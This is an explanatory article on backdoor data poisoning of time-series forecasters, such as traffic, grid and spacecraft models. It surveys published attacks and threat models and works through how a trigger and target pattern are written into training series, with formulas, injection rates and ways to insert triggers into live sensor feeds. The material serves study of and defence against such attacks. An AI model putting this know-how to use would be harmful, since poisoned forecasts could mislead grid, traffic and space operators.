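# Backdoor data poisoning of forecasting models: how triggers and target patterns are planted in training data

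## Forecasting models and what a backdoor is

A forecasting model uses the recent values of a quantity to predict its next ones, such as the traffic on a road over the coming hour or tomorrow's load on a power grid. It learns from a long record of earlier values. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model forecasts normally until a particular short signal, called the trigger, appears in the recent values. It then forecasts a future that the attacker chose in advance, called the target pattern. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters part of the training record and the victim, unaware of the change, trains the model as usual.

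### Series, windows and horizons

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time. A multivariate series holds several such lists, called channels, measured at the same times. For example, the California transport department's measurement system, PeMS, records road traffic with more than 39,000 highway detectors, and researchers use the readings in five-minute steps, or 288 a day. Lin, Liu and colleagues describe this data in *BACKTIME* (2024), the first published backdoor attack on multivariate forecasters. PEMS03, one extract from PeMS, has 358 channels and 26,208 steps, or 91 days.

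A forecaster takes the last L steps of the channels and predicts the next H steps, where H is called the horizon. Experiments on traffic data mostly set both to 12 five-minute steps, so the model receives one hour of data and predicts the next hour. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a convention that horizons under 96 steps are short-term and those of 96 or more are long-term, with 720 steps a common maximum. At five-minute steps, that maximum would be two and a half days.

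The training data is one long record, so the trainer has to cut examples out of it. At a given time t, the L steps before t are the history and the H steps from t onwards are the future that the model should predict. Each pair of history and future is a window. The trainer moves t forward one step at a time, so a series of N steps yields N − L − H + 1 windows, and neighbouring windows are almost identical.

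The future of one window is part of the history of later ones, and *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this overlap matters a great deal for security. When L and H are both 12, a single detector reading appears in 24 windows. The model has to predict it in twelve of them and uses it to predict later readings in the other twelve. In general, a run of k altered steps enters L + H + k − 1 windows. An attacker who rewrites eleven consecutive readings, which cover less than an hour, therefore changes 34 training examples.

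### Measuring the error of a forecast

Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded futures, averaged over all windows. The usual yardstick for the finished model is the mean absolute error. For one channel and one window, with predictions p₁ to p_H and true values y₁ to y_H, it is

MAE = (|p₁ − y₁| + |p₂ − y₂| + … + |p_H − y_H|) / H

and a reported figure averages this over channels and windows as well. If a model predicts 100, 110 and 120 vehicles and the detector then counts 104, 108 and 126, the errors are 4, 2 and 6 and the mean absolute error is 4.

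The result is in the units of the series, so errors on different datasets can't be compared directly. Lin and colleagues trained three forecasters on unpoisoned PEMS03 traffic data and measured errors of roughly 16 to 20. The average error on a dataset of transformer temperatures was 1.25, but this doesn't mean those forecasts were better. Judging whether an error of 18 is ordinary for traffic data requires comparing it with the errors of other models on the same data.

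### The datasets and models that recur

The same few public datasets appear in nearly all of this work. Besides PEMS03, the traffic extracts include PEMS04 with 307 channels and PEMS08 with 170. Weather contains 21 measurements from a station in Jena, Germany. *BACKTIME* describes it in prose as covering some 1,600 locations in the United States, but that description fits a different dataset of the same name, and the paper's own table and source link point to Jena. Electricity records the power consumption of a few hundred customers, whose daily cycles are very similar. ETT (electricity transformer temperature) comes from China. Its ETTm1 version has seven channels, the oil temperature and six load measurements, recorded every 15 minutes for two years.

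Many of the forecasters are Transformers, neural networks that compute how much weight to give each part of the input when processing every other part. FEDformer does part of this computation on the frequencies in the series, which it obtains with a Fourier transform. Autoformer finds stretches of the series that resemble each other at a regular interval and combines them. iTransformer treats each channel's whole history as a single unit and relates the channels to one another. TimesNet, which is not a Transformer, finds the main periods in the data, folds the series into a two-dimensional grid along those periods, and processes the grid much as an image model would.

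### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored forecaster's predictions stay close to the actual future values when its input history doesn't contain the trigger. When the trigger is present, the forecast follows the target pattern in the channels the attacker selected. The forecasts for the other channels must stay unchanged, as Nguyen, Liang and colleagues specify in *TimeGuard* (2026).

On a road network, the trigger might be four slightly odd readings from a group of detectors, and the target pattern a steady climb in traffic that looks like the start of a jam. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, suggest that an attacker could use such a forecast to cause real congestion on other roads, because drivers who believe it would detour onto them. Lin and colleagues worry about traffic lights, since some cities already use data-driven forecasts to help time them.

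An adversarial example can produce an equally bad forecast without poisoned training data. The attacker makes a small change to the input when the model is used. Liu, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting*, disturbed the forecast of one series by changing a few past values in a small number of other series. An attacker can also aim for a particular forecast. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of large pre-trained forecasters, describes attacks that either push the forecast away from its original value or pull it towards a future the attacker has chosen. A forecast that moves towards an attacker's target therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Evidence of a backdoor has to come from comparing the model with one of the same type trained on a clean copy of the data, on which a planted trigger should have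 much less effect.

Poisoning can also simply make a model worse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning because it aims to make the system useless to everyone, and notes that it can usually be detected from ordinary performance figures. In *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could shift a smart home's predicted energy consumption by up to 287%. The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes attacks on electricity load and temperature records that worked even with detectors in place, so detection is not guaranteed.

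The usual test figures are much less useful for detecting a backdoor, because the owner tests the model on data without the trigger, where it is meant to perform well. This makes the attack harder to notice, but it also requires someone to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use. In NIST's classification, backdoor attacks are the only kind that requires control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

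### From images to time series

The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow Post-it note on them. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. To plant the backdoor, they put the trigger on some of the training images, changed the labels of those images to the attacker's chosen class, and trained the model as usual. They had in mind customers who pay an outside firm to train a model and then check only its accuracy.

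Backdoor attacks on time series models followed within three years. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) attacked several models, including a heartbeat classifier. They modified a trained model's weights so that adding a short wave to certain abnormal heartbeats made the model classify them as normal. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) set out principles for designing triggers on time series. Its attack, TimeTrojan, was tested on six classifiers and six datasets and reached a 100% success rate in most cases, with no loss of accuracy on clean samples.

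Triggers designed for images did not work well on time series. An image has thousands of pixels in which to hide a pattern, but a heartbeat recording may be a single line of about a hundred values, so a fixed bump stands out. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a second network to generate a different, realistic-looking trigger for each sample. FreqBack, from *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025), avoided this computationally demanding step by using frequency analysis to shape the trigger. It succeeded more than 90% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean data by less than 3%.

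Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, attacked a finished classifier without any access to its original training data by training it further on artificial data. With their best-balanced trigger, the attack worked 86.3% of the time on average. But accuracy on clean samples dropped by 7.9 percentage points, enough for a careful owner to notice, so access to the original data evidently helps an attacker stay hidden.

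All these attacks made a model output a wrong label. In 2024, Lin and colleagues attacked forecasting models with BackTime, which picks moments in the training data that are easy to poison and trains a network to generate the triggers. On the PEMS03 dataset, the average distance between the forecasts and the target pattern was 35.62 for clean models and 17.52 for attacked models that received the trigger. Clean models had an average error of 17.27 on clean inputs, so the attacked models followed the target pattern about as closely as clean models follow the real future. The attacked models' error on clean inputs was only slightly higher, at 18.23.

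### What changes when the output is a sequence

A classification dataset stores each label separately from its sample. To poison a heartbeat classifier, for example, an attacker can add a trigger to a recording and change its label from "abnormal" to "normal", and the recording still looks much as it did. A forecasting dataset has no separate labels because the model learns to predict the next stretch of the series. The attacker therefore has to write the target pattern into the series itself, directly after the trigger in the basic form of the attack. The target pattern is usually longer than the trigger, and both have to pass for normal data, so Lin and colleagues limit their size. The target pattern also becomes part of the input history for later windows, which a changed label never does.

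Live forecasting also places tighter limits on timing. The trigger generator of Jiang and colleagues takes a complete sample and returns a pattern of the same length, which works when the whole heartbeat has already been recorded. But if an attacker wants a detector to report a certain value at 8:00 in a live forecast, that value must be ready before 8:00, because afterwards the true reading has already gone to the forecasting system. The trigger can therefore depend only on earlier data. The attacker could in principle look ahead in the training record, but a trigger that used later values could not be reproduced once the model was in use.

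A forecasting model's output is also continuous. A classifier either outputs the attacker's class or doesn't, but a forecast can fall anywhere between the true future and the target pattern. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a later attack on forecasts for electricity distribution networks, lists this among the difficulties specific to forecasting, along with the real-time constraint and the problem of deciding which training examples are poisoned.

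That last problem comes from the windows. Suppose the trigger is four steps long and the target pattern seven, the lengths that Lin and colleagues use, and each window has twelve steps of history and twelve of future. The trigger and pattern together then overlap 34 windows, but only one has the complete trigger in its history and the complete pattern in its future. Six more have the whole trigger in their history but only the last one to six steps of the pattern in their future. The other 27 train the model on something else. For example, the history in twelve of them ends before the trigger begins, so they train the model to predict the trigger.

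Lin and colleagues handle this with "soft identification". A window counts towards the backdoor only if its history contains the entire trigger, and its weight grows with the share of the target pattern in its future. In their standard setting, the attacker places events at 3% of the time steps. If these were spread evenly, there would be one about every 33 steps. Each would overlap 34 windows, so practically every training window would contain at least part of an event.

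## What the attacker can change and wants to achieve

A backdoor attack requires access to the training data and, later, to the live input. A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can access and wants. Research on backdoor attacks against forecasting models uses three threat models, which differ mainly in how much of the training the attacker controls.

### Poisoned data for an unknown model

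In BackTime, by Lin and colleagues, the attacker poisons a dataset and the victim trains a model on it. The attacker chooses the times, the channels and the target pattern. Liu and colleagues adopt the same setting for TDBA, in which the target pattern can start some time after the trigger. Their attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, optimisation algorithm or training settings. Liu and colleagues have in mind organisations that train private models on public datasets or on data from an outside supplier.

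The attacker still has to know the data well. In TDBA, the attacker has full access to the training set and uses it to train a surrogate model, a forecaster that stands in for the victim's. Obioma and colleagues, who study defences, also allow the surrogate to come from the same family of models as the victim's. Their attacker can't change how the victim trains or alter the series after delivering it, but in their hardest test the attacker also knows the defence's algorithm and settings and can try every candidate poison against it in advance. Testing against such an attacker is sensible because a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand a poorly informed one, though the test provides little evidence of how many real attackers would know this much.

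### Outsourced training

BadTime, the attack on long-range forecasts, gives the attacker more power. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim uploads its data, model architecture and training configuration to an outside platform, which the attacker controls. The attacker can poison the data and change the training procedure, but must leave the architecture unchanged because the victim can inspect it when the model comes back. Gu and colleagues assumed much the same kind of victim for their 2017 street-sign backdoor.

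Control of the training run helps the attacker because poisoned windows are rare and ordinary training gives every window equal weight. BadTime's attacker can give errors on the poisoned windows more weight, and doesn't have to guess the victim's model because the victim hands it over. An attacker who only supplies data can't change the victim's training procedure, so we can't infer from BadTime's results what a poisoned dataset would achieve alone. Nguyen and colleagues instead adopt BackTime's threat model for their work on defences.

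### A model that keeps learning

The third threat model comes from *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, in which Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a risk they identified with engineers at the European Space Agency's operations centre. Forecasting models can help operators monitor a spacecraft's health from its telemetry, the stream of readings it sends about its own condition. Operators have to retrain these models regularly or fine-tune them (continue their training on newer data) because conditions in space and the phases of a mission change. Every update is another opportunity for an attacker to poison the model, who could alter the telemetry on its way to the operators or change the copies stored on a server.

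Such an attacker needs to reach only the data for one update, not the original training record. Someone who can alter telemetry in transit could also use the same access later to insert the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues warn that a model that keeps predicting faults could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, which shuts down all but its essential functions.

This setting is also harder to audit. The auditor may not have permission to see the fine-tuning data, a subcontractor may have trained the model, or the training may have taken place on board the spacecraft. A response that looks like a backdoor may also be legitimate. For example, if operators introduce a new sequence of commands, the model should learn that a certain pattern in the readings leads to a certain reaction. Kotowski and colleagues therefore want methods that reconstruct a suspicious trigger, so that an expert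 who knows the spacecraft can judge whether an attacker put it there.

### Getting the trigger into the live input

A planted backdoor does nothing until the trigger reaches the model. In BackTime's setting, the trigger has to occupy the most recent readings before the forecast. Xiang and colleagues list three ways to put it there: tampering with a few sensors or smart meters, falsifying their readings in transit, or compromising a data feed further upstream. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could create the trigger physically in road traffic by controlling the flow of vehicles at an intersection. The detectors would record that traffic correctly, so a search for falsified readings would find nothing.

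Some triggers also require the attacker to read live data. BackTime's generator computes each trigger from the readings just before it, so the attacker has to obtain those readings as they arrive. An attacker using a fixed trigger doesn't need them.

The trigger's effect doesn't last long either. If the model's input covers 12 time steps and the trigger takes up four, the complete trigger stays in the input for nine consecutive forecasts and then starts to drop out. On five-minute traffic data, an attacker who wanted to distort forecasts for a whole evening would have to insert the trigger repeatedly.

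### The attacker's goals

The attacker wants a backdoored model, which forecasts accurately when the trigger is absent and, when it is present, produces the target pattern in the attacked channels without changing the forecasts in the others. Liu and colleagues list unchanged forecasts in the other channels among their goals, but Lin and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues don't. Liu and colleagues also want the target pattern to appear only at the chosen steps, so the rest of the forecast in an attacked channel should remain accurate too.

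Leaving the other channels alone helps hide the attack. An attacker who wants the model to forecast a false traffic jam on one road gains nothing from strange forecasts for fifty others, and those forecasts would give the operator a reason to investigate.

### What a false forecast is for

A wrong forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues describe a highway between a city and its suburbs, where traffic peaks between 17:00 and 19:00. The attacker inserts the trigger at about 18:00. The model then forecasts congestion half an hour later on the side roads and an hour later on the highway, so drivers avoid the side roads that could have relieved the highway. Around metro stations, the false congestion comes after two and a half hours, when passengers leave the trains. The experiments did not test a delay this long, because their forecasts covered at most 12 steps, or one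 hour of traffic data.

Electricity companies use load forecasts to decide how much generation to have ready. If a forecast of the evening peak is too low, the company may have to buy power at short notice, and if it is too high, the company pays for capacity it doesn't need. Xiang and colleagues mention widespread blackouts as a possible result of manipulated long-term forecasts, but they measured forecast errors and did not simulate a grid.

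In finance, Liu and colleagues suggest a target pattern in which the forecast shows a share price rising several days later. An attacker who knew that a fund traded on this forecast could buy the shares first. But the recent prices in the model's input come from a market that many people watch, so to insert a trigger, the attacker would have to move the price with real trades or corrupt the fund's own copy of the data.

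### When the target is a costly decision

*Mind the Intention*, the June 2026 study of electricity distribution, examines how a false forecast harms the decisions based on it. The operator of a local network has to plan around solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric-car chargers. A model forecasts the next day, and a solver uses the forecast to choose a schedule, such as when to charge the batteries and when to buy power. In the attack, called GridTroj, the attacker's goal is to make that schedule expensive or unsafe. The shape of the false forecast matters only insofar as it serves this goal, since a large error at an hour when little depends on the forecast may do no harm.

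The researchers simulated four standard test networks, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points, and three planning tasks. One task controls voltage, another minimises the cost of buying and storing power, and the third combines both and adds car charging. They ran 200 scenarios for each task on each network. In each scenario they computed a schedule from the forecast, applied it to what happened, and compared the result with the best schedule possible under perfect foresight. The table gives the average excess over that optimum.

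| Task | Clean forecaster | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Cost of power | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Combined, with car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

The 87.3% comes from the voltage control score, which adds penalties for voltages outside the permitted range to the energy lost in the wires, so it is not an increase in cost. The share of such violations rose from 0.12% to 0.80%, which is still small. In the second task, which is the easiest to interpret in money, the network spent 1.3% more than necessary with a clean forecaster and 18.5% more under attack.

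In one example on the 33-point network, the loss came about because the triggered forecast put solar output too high, so the schedule didn't store enough energy in the batteries. The network then had to buy power at peak prices, and many cars lost charging time in the evening. The voltage equipment settings were unaffected. In a harsher version, where the operator couldn't limit car charging in real time, the solver found no schedule within the network's limits.

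These figures assume that the operator fixes the charging plan and all on/off decisions a day ahead. An operator who could revise them during the day would probably lose less. The threat model is also partly unclear. *Mind the Intention* describes an attacker who sees the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and of the planning task but knows nothing of the model's architecture or training. In its method, however, the attacker trains a forecaster together with the trigger generator and ends up with both a poisoned dataset and a backdoored model. The paper reports no separate result for a victim who receives only the dataset and trains a model from scratch, so the measured losses fit outsourced training at least as well as data poisoning.

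### Incidents outside research

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone outside research poisoning a forecasting model's training data, with or without a backdoor. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim could easily mistake a triggered forecast for an ordinary bad one. However, people have tampered with the kind of sensors that forecasters depend on.

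Two Colorado farmers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect insurance money for low rainfall, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. These simple methods created a false record of the weather. The National Weather Service operated some of the gauges. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay a total of more than $6.5 million.

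A more recent case concerns live readings. Mealha (2026) reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that on 6 April 2026 the temperature at a weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose by 4°C in twelve minutes. The betting site Polymarket settled bets on the temperature in Paris using only this sensor, and a user who had bet on a high reading made almost €30,000. The reading spiked again later that month, on 19 April according to Mealha and on 15 April according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). This time a trader made a profit of $21,398 from $119. No other station in the area recorded the spike.

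After its technicians inspected the station, the French weather service filed a police complaint for tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The police were still investigating in late April, and the popular theory that someone had used a hair dryer was only a rumour.

Both cases make it more plausible that an attacker could gain access to sensors. But neither involved a forecasting model, because the false readings were worth money by themselves. Someone who can falsify a sensor's readings may often have a simpler way to profit than planting a backdoor.

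### How plausible the attack is

Poisoning is a concern mainly because few organisations collect all their own data. Obioma and colleagues note that forecasting models often learn from long histories combined from many sensors and different kinds of sources, so an attacker may need to compromise only one supplier. On electricity networks, consumers and outside vendors increasingly run the solar panels and batteries that produce the data. If a company automatically retrains its model on whatever data arrives, an attacker who fails once can try again at the next update.

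Poisoning a public dataset such as PEMS03 carries a narrower risk, because it would harm only someone who trained a model on the poisoned copy and then ran that model on live data the attacker could also change. Most people who download such datasets use them to compare models and never deploy the models they train.

The strongest reason for doubt is how much access the experiments give the attacker. In BackTime's standard setting, the attacker poisons 30% of the channels, which on PEMS03 means 107 of the 358 detectors. Events start at 3% of the time steps and each rewrites eleven readings, so unless events overlap, the attacker rewrites about a third of each attacked detector's training record. When the model is in use, the attacker has to write four successive readings to the same 107 detectors within 20 minutes. An attacker would need control of the feed or database through which all the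 readings pass, because tampering with that many detectors at the roadside would be impractical. The published experiments only edit the values in a file or a simulation.

An attacker with that much control over live data might not need a backdoor at all, since an adversarial example can distort a forecast without any poisoning. *Mind the Intention* reports larger losses from backdoors. When the task was to minimise the cost of power, an adversarial attack left the cost 10.3% above the optimum, compared with 18.5% for GridTroj. But the adversarial attack targeted an older type of forecaster, so the comparison is not fair. The practical advantage of a backdoor is that the attacker does the difficult work before training and later only has to insert a trigger that the model already responds to.

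The attack is most plausible for someone who already has lasting access to a data feed, such as a supplier's employee or an intruder in the supplier's systems. The attack also requires much less access when the forecaster has few inputs. The electricity study used seven input variables. In the combined task, attacking one of them raised the excess over the optimum to 22.4%, and attacking three produced the full 27.8%.

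## Writing the trigger and target pattern into the series, and why the model learns them

An attacker poisons a training series by editing it in many separate places. Each edit, called a poisoning event, replaces a few readings with the trigger and some later readings with the target pattern.

### One poisoning event

Suppose a traffic detector counts vehicles in five-minute steps, and the forecasting model uses 12 steps of history to predict the next 12. The trigger lasts four steps and the target pattern lasts seven. The attacker picks step 101 as the start of an event. The detector counted 60 vehicles at step 100.

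The attacker overwrites steps 101 to 104 with the trigger and steps 105 to 111 with the target pattern. The pattern is a list of changes from the last clean value, which is 60. Here the changes are +6, +12, +18, +24, +18, +12 and +6. This rise and fall resembles the cone-shaped pattern that Nguyen and colleagues use by default in their tests.

| Step | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 110 | 111 |
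|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 63 | 57 | 64 | 58 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 78 | 72 | 66 |

From step 105 on, the planted readings exceed the original ones by 4 to 24 vehicles, about 14 on average. In a multivariate series, the attacker usually plants readings at the same steps in every attacked channel, starting from each channel's last clean value.

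Obioma and colleagues give a general formula that covers the published attacks:

X[τ : τ + ℓg, c] ← g

X[s : s + ℓp, c] ← p + a, with s = τ + ℓg + δ

Here X[i : j, c] means the readings of channel c from step i through step j − 1, and the arrow means "overwrite with". The event starts at step τ with a trigger g of length ℓg. The target pattern p has length ℓp and starts at step s, and the attacker adds the starting level a to each value of p. In the toy series, τ is 101, s is 105 and a is 60.

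The remaining symbol, δ, is the delay between the trigger and the target pattern. BackTime sets it to zero. TDBA draws a separate delay for each event and channel. Liu and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks, whose target patterns had to start at fixed positions and at the same time in all variables.

Lin and colleagues' printed formula for BackTime's target contains a slip. It repeats the trigger's symbol where the target pattern should stand, so a reader who followed it literally would write the trigger twice. Nguyen and colleagues give the correct form:

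X[t : t + ℓp, c] ← X[t − ℓg − 1, c] + p

In this version, t is the first step of the target pattern. With t = 105 and a four-step trigger, the starting level is the reading at step 100, just before the trigger.

Starting the target pattern from a recent reading makes it less conspicuous. A road may carry 20 vehicles per step at night and 300 at rush hour, so a fixed sequence of counts would look out of place at one time or the other. The reading at step 100 is also in the model's input history, which gives the model the information it needs to calculate the pattern's starting value.

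### What the model sees in the 34 windows

The 11 altered readings enter 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows, whose first predicted steps run from 90 to 123.

| First predicted step | Windows | Altered readings in the history | Altered readings in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–101 | 12 | None | Part or all of the event |
| 102–104 | 3 | First one to three steps of the trigger | Rest of the trigger, whole pattern |
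| 105 | 1 | Whole trigger | Whole pattern |
| 106–111 | 6 | Whole trigger, start of the pattern | Last six to one steps of the pattern |
| 112–113 | 2 | Whole trigger, whole pattern | None |
| 114–123 | 10 | Last ten to one steps of the event | None |

The nine windows whose first predicted step is between 105 and 113 have the whole trigger in their history. Only the window whose predictions start at step 105 matches the situation during an attack, when the trigger occupies the latest four readings and the whole target pattern is still to come.

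BackTime's soft identification gives partial weight to the six windows that follow. In its linear form, the weights from step 105 to step 111 are 7/7, 6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each weight is the share of the pattern still ahead. They add up to 4, so one event counts as much as four complete examples. For a pattern of length ℓp, the total is (ℓp + 1)/2, as long as the trigger stays in the history until the pattern has passed. These weights affect only the attacker's training of the surrogate and the trigger generator. The victim's training weights all 34 windows equally.

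The partial windows also differ from a real attack, in which ordinary readings would follow the trigger. In the window at 108, for example, the history ends with the trigger followed by planted readings of 66, 72 and 78. The partial windows mostly train the model to continue a target pattern that has already begun.

The first twelve windows in the table only hinder training, because the model can't predict an event that hasn't begun. They probably explain part of the accuracy lost to poisoning. Across five datasets and six types of forecaster, Obioma and colleagues found that models trained on clean data had a clean error 10.7% lower, on average, than models trained on data poisoned by BackTime. The gap was widest on Electricity, where the mean error was 369 with clean training data and 611 with poisoned data.

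### What an injection rate of 3% amounts to

BackTime's standard injection rate of 3% includes only the steps at which events start. Each event spans 11 steps, so the attacker can alter up to 3% × 11 = 33% of the steps in an attacked channel.

On PEMS03, the usual training split is the first 60% of the series, or about 15,700 steps. An injection rate of 3% means about 470 events, which alter at most 5,200 readings in each attacked channel. If the attacker poisons 30% of the channels, just under 10% of all training readings could be false.

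These figures are upper bounds because events can overlap. If each step had an independent 3% chance of starting an event, the share of altered steps would be 1 − 0.97¹¹, or 28.5%. Events in actual attacks often cluster, which increases the overlap. When BackTime poisoned the Electricity dataset for one forecaster, 85% of the events fell within the same sixth of the day.

The share of complete examples is much closer to the stated rate. Each event produces one window with the whole trigger in its history and the whole pattern in its future, so about 3% of the windows are complete examples unless another event overwrites part of them. Up to 21% have the whole trigger in their history and at least one step of the pattern in their future.

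A model can still learn the backdoor from fewer events. Obioma and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by its implanted effect, which is the attack success rate on test windows with the trigger inserted, minus the same model's rate without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of forecasts that lie closer to the target pattern than to the true future. An implanted effect of 0 means the trigger makes no difference, and a value near 1 means it almost always produces the attacker's forecast.

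Reducing BackTime's injection rate to 1% lowered the implanted effect in FEDformer from about 0.81 to 0.68 on PEMS03 and from 0.95 to 0.47 on Weather, but the effect on Electricity was still 0.92. At this rate, the attacker alters at most 11% of the steps in each attacked channel.

### Why training links the trigger to the target pattern

Ordinary training treats planted future values exactly like real ones. Obioma and colleagues work out what an ideal model would learn from poisoned data under squared error, a training loss that averages the squared forecasting errors.

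Take a history x and all the futures Y that followed it in the training data. If the model forecasts the value a after this history, then

average of (Y − a)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − a)²

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast. The loss is therefore smallest when a equals the mean of the recorded futures. With E[Y | x] for the mean of Y after history x, the best forecast is

f*(x) = E[Y | x]

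Now suppose that x contains the trigger and that the trigger never occurs naturally. Every future that follows x is then a poisoned one, so Y = Y₀ + Δ. Here Y₀ is what would have happened without the attack, and Δ is the planted deviation, meaning the difference between the planted readings and the natural ones. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which gives

f*(x) = E[Y₀ | x] + E[Δ | x]

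and therefore

f*(x) − E[Y₀ | x] = E[Δ | x]

According to Proposition 1 in the study, poisoning shifts the triggered forecast by exactly the average deviation planted after histories that contain the trigger. If that average is zero, poisoning doesn't change the forecast, and under squared error the model has no backdoor.

In the toy series, the attacker overwrites the readings completely, so Δ is the starting level plus the pattern, minus the natural readings. The natural readings cancel out of the formula, so the ideal triggered forecast is the exact sequence the attacker wrote, which is 66, 72, 78, 84, 78, 72 and 66.

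The attacker can vary the planted sequence from event to event. If each deviation is a shared part plus random variation, the model learns the shared part and the variation averages out. With n independent events, the error in estimating the shared part is proportional to 1/√n. For example, if the planted deviations vary by 20 vehicles, the error is about 10 vehicles with four events and about 1 with 400.

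Tests with noisy poison only partly agree with this explanation. In these tests, every planted trigger and target pattern included random variation about as large as the natural short-term variation in the series. Averaged over six forecasters, BackTime's implanted effect hardly changed on PEMS03, from 0.61 to 0.59, but it fell from 0.76 to 0.49 on Weather and from 0.83 to 0.47 on Electricity. The proposition describes a model with unlimited data and flexibility, which real models lack. Noise also makes the trigger harder to recognise, and averaging the targets can't correct that.

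The proposition concerns the average deviation for a given history, so the deviations can still cancel out over the whole dataset. In one test, the attacker pushed the target up or down depending on how the channel had moved before the trigger, and the deviation averaged about zero over all events. On Electricity, the implanted effect was still about 0.7 in both FEDformer and iTransformer. On PEMS03, it was 0.58 in iTransformer but only 0.06 in FEDformer, which evidently failed to learn the rule. A nonzero average deviation for a given history is necessary for this kind of backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn it.

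### When natural readings resemble the trigger

The derivation assumes that the history alone shows whether the trigger is present. In practice, some natural readings may resemble the trigger so closely that the model can't tell them apart. The forecast then becomes an average over both kinds of history. If a share q of the matching windows is poisoned, and the natural future would be the same in both groups, the shift is

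q × E[Δ | x]

Suppose the vehicle count at some future step is 84 after each poisoned history and 60 after each natural look-alike. With 300 poisoned windows and 100 look-alikes, q is 75% and the forecast is 78, which counts as a successful attack because it is closer to the attacker's 84 than to the natural 60. With the same 300 poisoned windows and 900 look-alikes, q is 25% and the forecast is 66, which counts as a failure because it is closer to 60.

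Obioma and colleagues made BackTime's trigger smaller on PEMS03 by quadrupling the penalty on its size, and the implanted effect barely changed, at 0.79 compared with 0.81 in the standard setting. A trigger that looks more like ordinary data is harder to notice, but it should also have more look-alikes, which could weaken the effect. The effect probably held up because the trigger appears in 107 channels at once. Small movements are common in one detector, but the same four-step movement in 107 detectors would be very rare.

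### Other training losses

The exact result holds only for squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median of the recorded futures, so it follows the majority. In the example with 300 poisoned windows and 100 look-alikes, the median is 84, the full target. With 900 look-alikes, it is 60, and the poison has no effect.

The median can also move when the average deviation is zero. If an attacker plants deviations of +10, +10 and −20 equally often, their mean is 0 but their median is +10. A model trained with absolute error could learn a backdoor from this data, while an ideal model trained with squared error would not.

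Most of the forecasters in these experiments are trained with the Smooth L1 loss, which acts like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones. The forecast that minimizes this loss is generally neither the mean nor the median. The poison still has to shift the centre of the recorded futures after a trigger, but the size of the shift need not equal the average deviation.

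The choice of loss made little difference. When Obioma and colleagues retrained FEDformer on PEMS08 data poisoned by BackTime, the implanted effect was 0.77 with Smooth L1, 0.73 with squared error and 0.78 with absolute error. The type of forecaster mattered much more. On PEMS03, BackTime's effect was 0.81 in FEDformer but only 0.12 in Informer, an older Transformer, even though the attacker had poisoned the data separately for each model.

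### Why similar poisoned windows help the attacker

A model rarely sees exactly the same history twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues analyse this with a simplified forecaster called a kernel regressor. It forecasts by taking a weighted average of all the futures in the training data, and gives more weight to those whose histories resemble the current one. The weight of a training history u for the current history x is

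K(x, u) = exp(−γ‖x − u‖²)

where ‖x − u‖ is the distance between the two histories and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Identical histories have a weight of 1, and very different ones a weight near 0.

Let x contain the trigger, let ŷ(x) be the model's forecast and let T(x) be the attacker's target, which is the starting level plus the pattern. The analysis shows that

‖ŷ(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ (N_b × M × ε) / (N_p × exp(−γσ²)) + L × σ

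The left side is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target. N_p is the number of poisoned windows and N_b the number of other windows. M is an upper limit on how far the other windows' futures lie from the target, and ε is the weight of the most similar of these windows. The spread σ is the root-mean-square distance between x and the poisoned histories. L limits how quickly the target changes as the history changes.

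The first term covers the pull of the other windows. Each has a weight of at most ε and pulls the forecast away by at most M, so their combined pull is at most N_b × M × ε. The poisoned windows pull the other way with a combined weight of at least N_p × exp(−γσ²). The second term accounts for the slight differences between their targets and the target for x, which arise because their starting levels differ.

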